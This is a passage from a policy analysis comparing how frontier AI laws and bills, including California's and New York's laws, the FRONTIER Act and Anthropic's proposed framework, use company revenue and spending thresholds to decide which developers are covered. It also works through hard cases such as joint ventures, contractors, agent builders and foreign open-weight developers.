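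Spending is not always easy to measure either. Suppose A buys $3 billion of chips, using 40% of their capacity for research and training and the rest to serve customers. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money "attributable to" AI development, which would be about $1.2 billion. If the research share were 30%, the amount would be $900 million, and A might fall below a $1 billion threshold. Ball's draft counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so on a plain reading it might count none of the chips in either case. Accountants routinely deal with questions like this, but a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the answer that keeps it below.

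The claim that frontier developers are few seems sound for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the United States. Caputo explains that these developers have been so visible because large pre-training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which officials can track. The claim will weaken if small teams learn to reach the frontier by other means. But it does not depend on the size of any single run, so evidence that capable models can fall below 10^26 FLOP does not undermine it. A developer that trains efficiently may still spend billions on experiments.

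### Company tests in current texts

California's law already relies heavily on company size. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The threshold was $100 million in an earlier version, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

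New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law replaces these thresholds with the same $500 million revenue test.

The FRONTIER Act sets two size tiers above its basic category of frontier developers. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Both totals include the developer's affiliates, cover the previous 36 months, and are recalculated on the first day of each month.

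Larger developers have more duties. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and register with the government. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A very large developer must also hire a licensed outside body to examine its governance and how it monitors risks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, estimates that roughly five companies are this large.

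Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, set a minimum revenue even for the basic category. *Congress moves at tech pace* had objected that this would let a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales train frontier models without any duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act has no minimum revenue for basic duties, but its upper tiers apply only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $20 billion before selling anything would still not need a safety framework or an audit.

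Anthropic's proposed framework for AI policy (2026) avoids this problem by covering any developer that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The company has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

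| Text | Company test | Must the company also train a model above a compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws, large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Yes, 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Yes, 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Yes, 10^26 |
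| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion, in a year | Yes, 10^25 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | AI research spending above $1 billion in the past or current calendar year | No |
| Ball's draft bill, safety frameworks | Frontier AI research spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | No |

In the laws now in force, company size therefore only narrows a group that a compute threshold has already selected. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, spends $15 billion on AI research and has never trained a model with more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It is not a frontier developer under California or New York law, and would not be one under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's framework and both spending tests would cover it. Any rule that keeps a compute threshold is also still open to arguments about what to count when a developer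 merges or distils models.

Even a test based only on spending needs some description of the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording counts research on models that learn from "extensive, diverse datasets" and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, which resembles the usual definitions of a general-purpose model. But this description is easier to write because it only has to identify a field of research, not distinguish one model from another.

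### Hard cases

A small firm that earns $10 million a year, spends $300 million a year and trains a model as capable as M with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside every test in the table. Such a firm is plausible because, at M's training cost of about $155 million, a company could train six such models for less than $1 billion. If the firm used more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have the basic duties in California but still none under Anthropic's framework. In either case, the EU AI Act would presume that the model belongs to the most advanced class, because the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold has no minimum company size.

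The state laws add up the revenue of affiliates, so a large company cannot easily escape them by training its models through a subsidiary with hardly any revenue. California's definition of an affiliate, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would count a subsidiary that the parent owns through a holding company but not one that the parent owns directly. A court would probably resist such a strange result, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "directly".

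Joint ventures are harder because they may have no controlling owner. If four companies each own a quarter of a laboratory, California's wording gives no percentage for deciding whether any of them is an affiliate. Ball's draft sets the threshold at 25% of the voting interests, so all four would count. If five companies each owned a fifth, none would count unless it had a controlling influence in some other way.

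Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the worry about evasion by noting that courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations, and that banking regulators look for common control behind separate companies. With so few firms at the frontier, a sham structure would be easy to notice. The argument is persuasive about shams but less helpful with a genuine joint venture. Adding up affiliates' money also doesn't by itself make the parent carry out the duties. The state definitions still define the developer as the company that trained the model, and that company may have neither the staff to assess the risks nor the money to pay a fine.

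Hiring a contractor to train a model can also make it unclear who the developer is. Suppose A chooses the data and goals for M but pays a cloud company to run the training. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A initiated the training, but the cloud company arguably did it. If both are developers, the cloud company might need a safety framework for a model whose release it does not control. Ball's draft handles this better because it defines the developer as whoever "determines" the objectives of training and "performs or directs" the work, which describes A. The draft also counts payments for contracted services toward its spending threshold, so A could not get below the threshold by outsourcing.

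A company that only builds agents on other developers' models meets none of these tests, however large it is. It might spend $2 billion a year on scaffolds and tools and run a million agents for its customers, but it has trained no frontier model. Its spending would probably not count under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording either, because that covers work to "develop or train" models. This fits poorly with one of their complaints about regulating models, that scaffolds increasingly determine what a system can do. If the company fine-tuned a model, Ball's draft would treat it as the developer of the result, but it would still have to spend $1 billion on frontier research to be covered.

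A legislature could also count spending on agents, but the rules might then cover banks and retailers that build agents for routine work. It seems better to give large operators of agents a few duties suited to what they control, such as maintaining the ability to stop every copy of an agent, than to make them write the same kind of safety framework as a model developer.

Rules on companies are hardest to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. Suppose the developer has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. New York's law applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If someone in Buffalo runs the model, that may satisfy the condition, but New York officials would have trouble collecting a fine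 from the developer.

They would also struggle to check the developer's size. Ball's draft measures spending under American accounting rules, which a foreign company may not follow. If the developer's government lent it a supercomputer for free, its recorded spending could be low despite its large resources. American companies that host the model could be regulated, but a law that applied only to developers would give them no duties. In this case, a rule about the model, or about services that offer it, is more useful than one about the company that trained it.

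### Size as a measure of risk

One objection to all these tests is that a company's size does not show how dangerous its models are. *More on SB 53*, a blog post critical of California's exemption for smaller developers, notes that the $500 million test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. A large supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would therefore need a safety framework, while a specialist AI company with $400 million of revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were more dangerous.

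One reply is that revenue shows which developers can afford to comply. An annual audit costing a few million dollars is a small expense for the supermarket chain but could ruin a start-up. That difference justifies using revenue to decide how much paperwork a developer must do, but not to decide whether anyone tests a dangerous model. Counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic suggests, would exempt the supermarket chain. But officials would then have to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

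Others worry that the rules will cover too many companies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley"; 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. His warning seems exaggerated if the bill keeps the framework's test, because a start-up could train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP and still not be covered until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. The framework also adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation and calls for a yearly review of the criteria.

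Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make the opposite mistake. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it focused only on a "handful of companies" and not on start-ups. That is a fair description of the top tier, but the basic category has no size test, so a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

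Dangerous models from small companies are a more serious problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to it. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would not be enough. They argue that such regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would have risks of their own, and they recommend investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure. Their argument reasonably supports the proposal as one part of a larger policy, but it does not justify leaving a small company's dangerous model untested.

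### Combining the two approaches

A law can use a company's size to decide whether it has standing duties, and a model's properties to decide which duties apply to that model. Security, whistleblower protection and a named executive in charge of safety concern the whole company, so these duties should not lapse because its latest model fell below a threshold. Testing before release concerns a particular model, and the need for it depends on what that model can do.

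Anthropic's framework divides the duties similarly. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also publish a system card when it released a covered model to the public that was materially more capable in a listed area of risk than any it had deployed before, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A's weekly updates would usually need only the regular report, but an update that greatly improved M's hacking ability would need its own card.

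The framework still leaves out the small firm with a model as capable as M. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously consider covering any developer, whatever its size, whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities. They also recognize that a developer could avoid the duties by not looking for those abilities. To prevent this, the law could require an outside body to run a short set of standard tests on every model above 10^25 FLOP. A small firm whose model passed would have no further duties. If the model failed, the firm would have to add safeguards to it before release, but would not be subject to the audits and company-wide reports required of a large developer.

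Another proposal, described in Lawfare, would leave much of the detail to an industry self-regulatory organisation. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The organisation could probably revise a list of tests faster than Congress. But Congress would still have to decide which developers must join, and a membership rule based only on size would again leave out the small firm.
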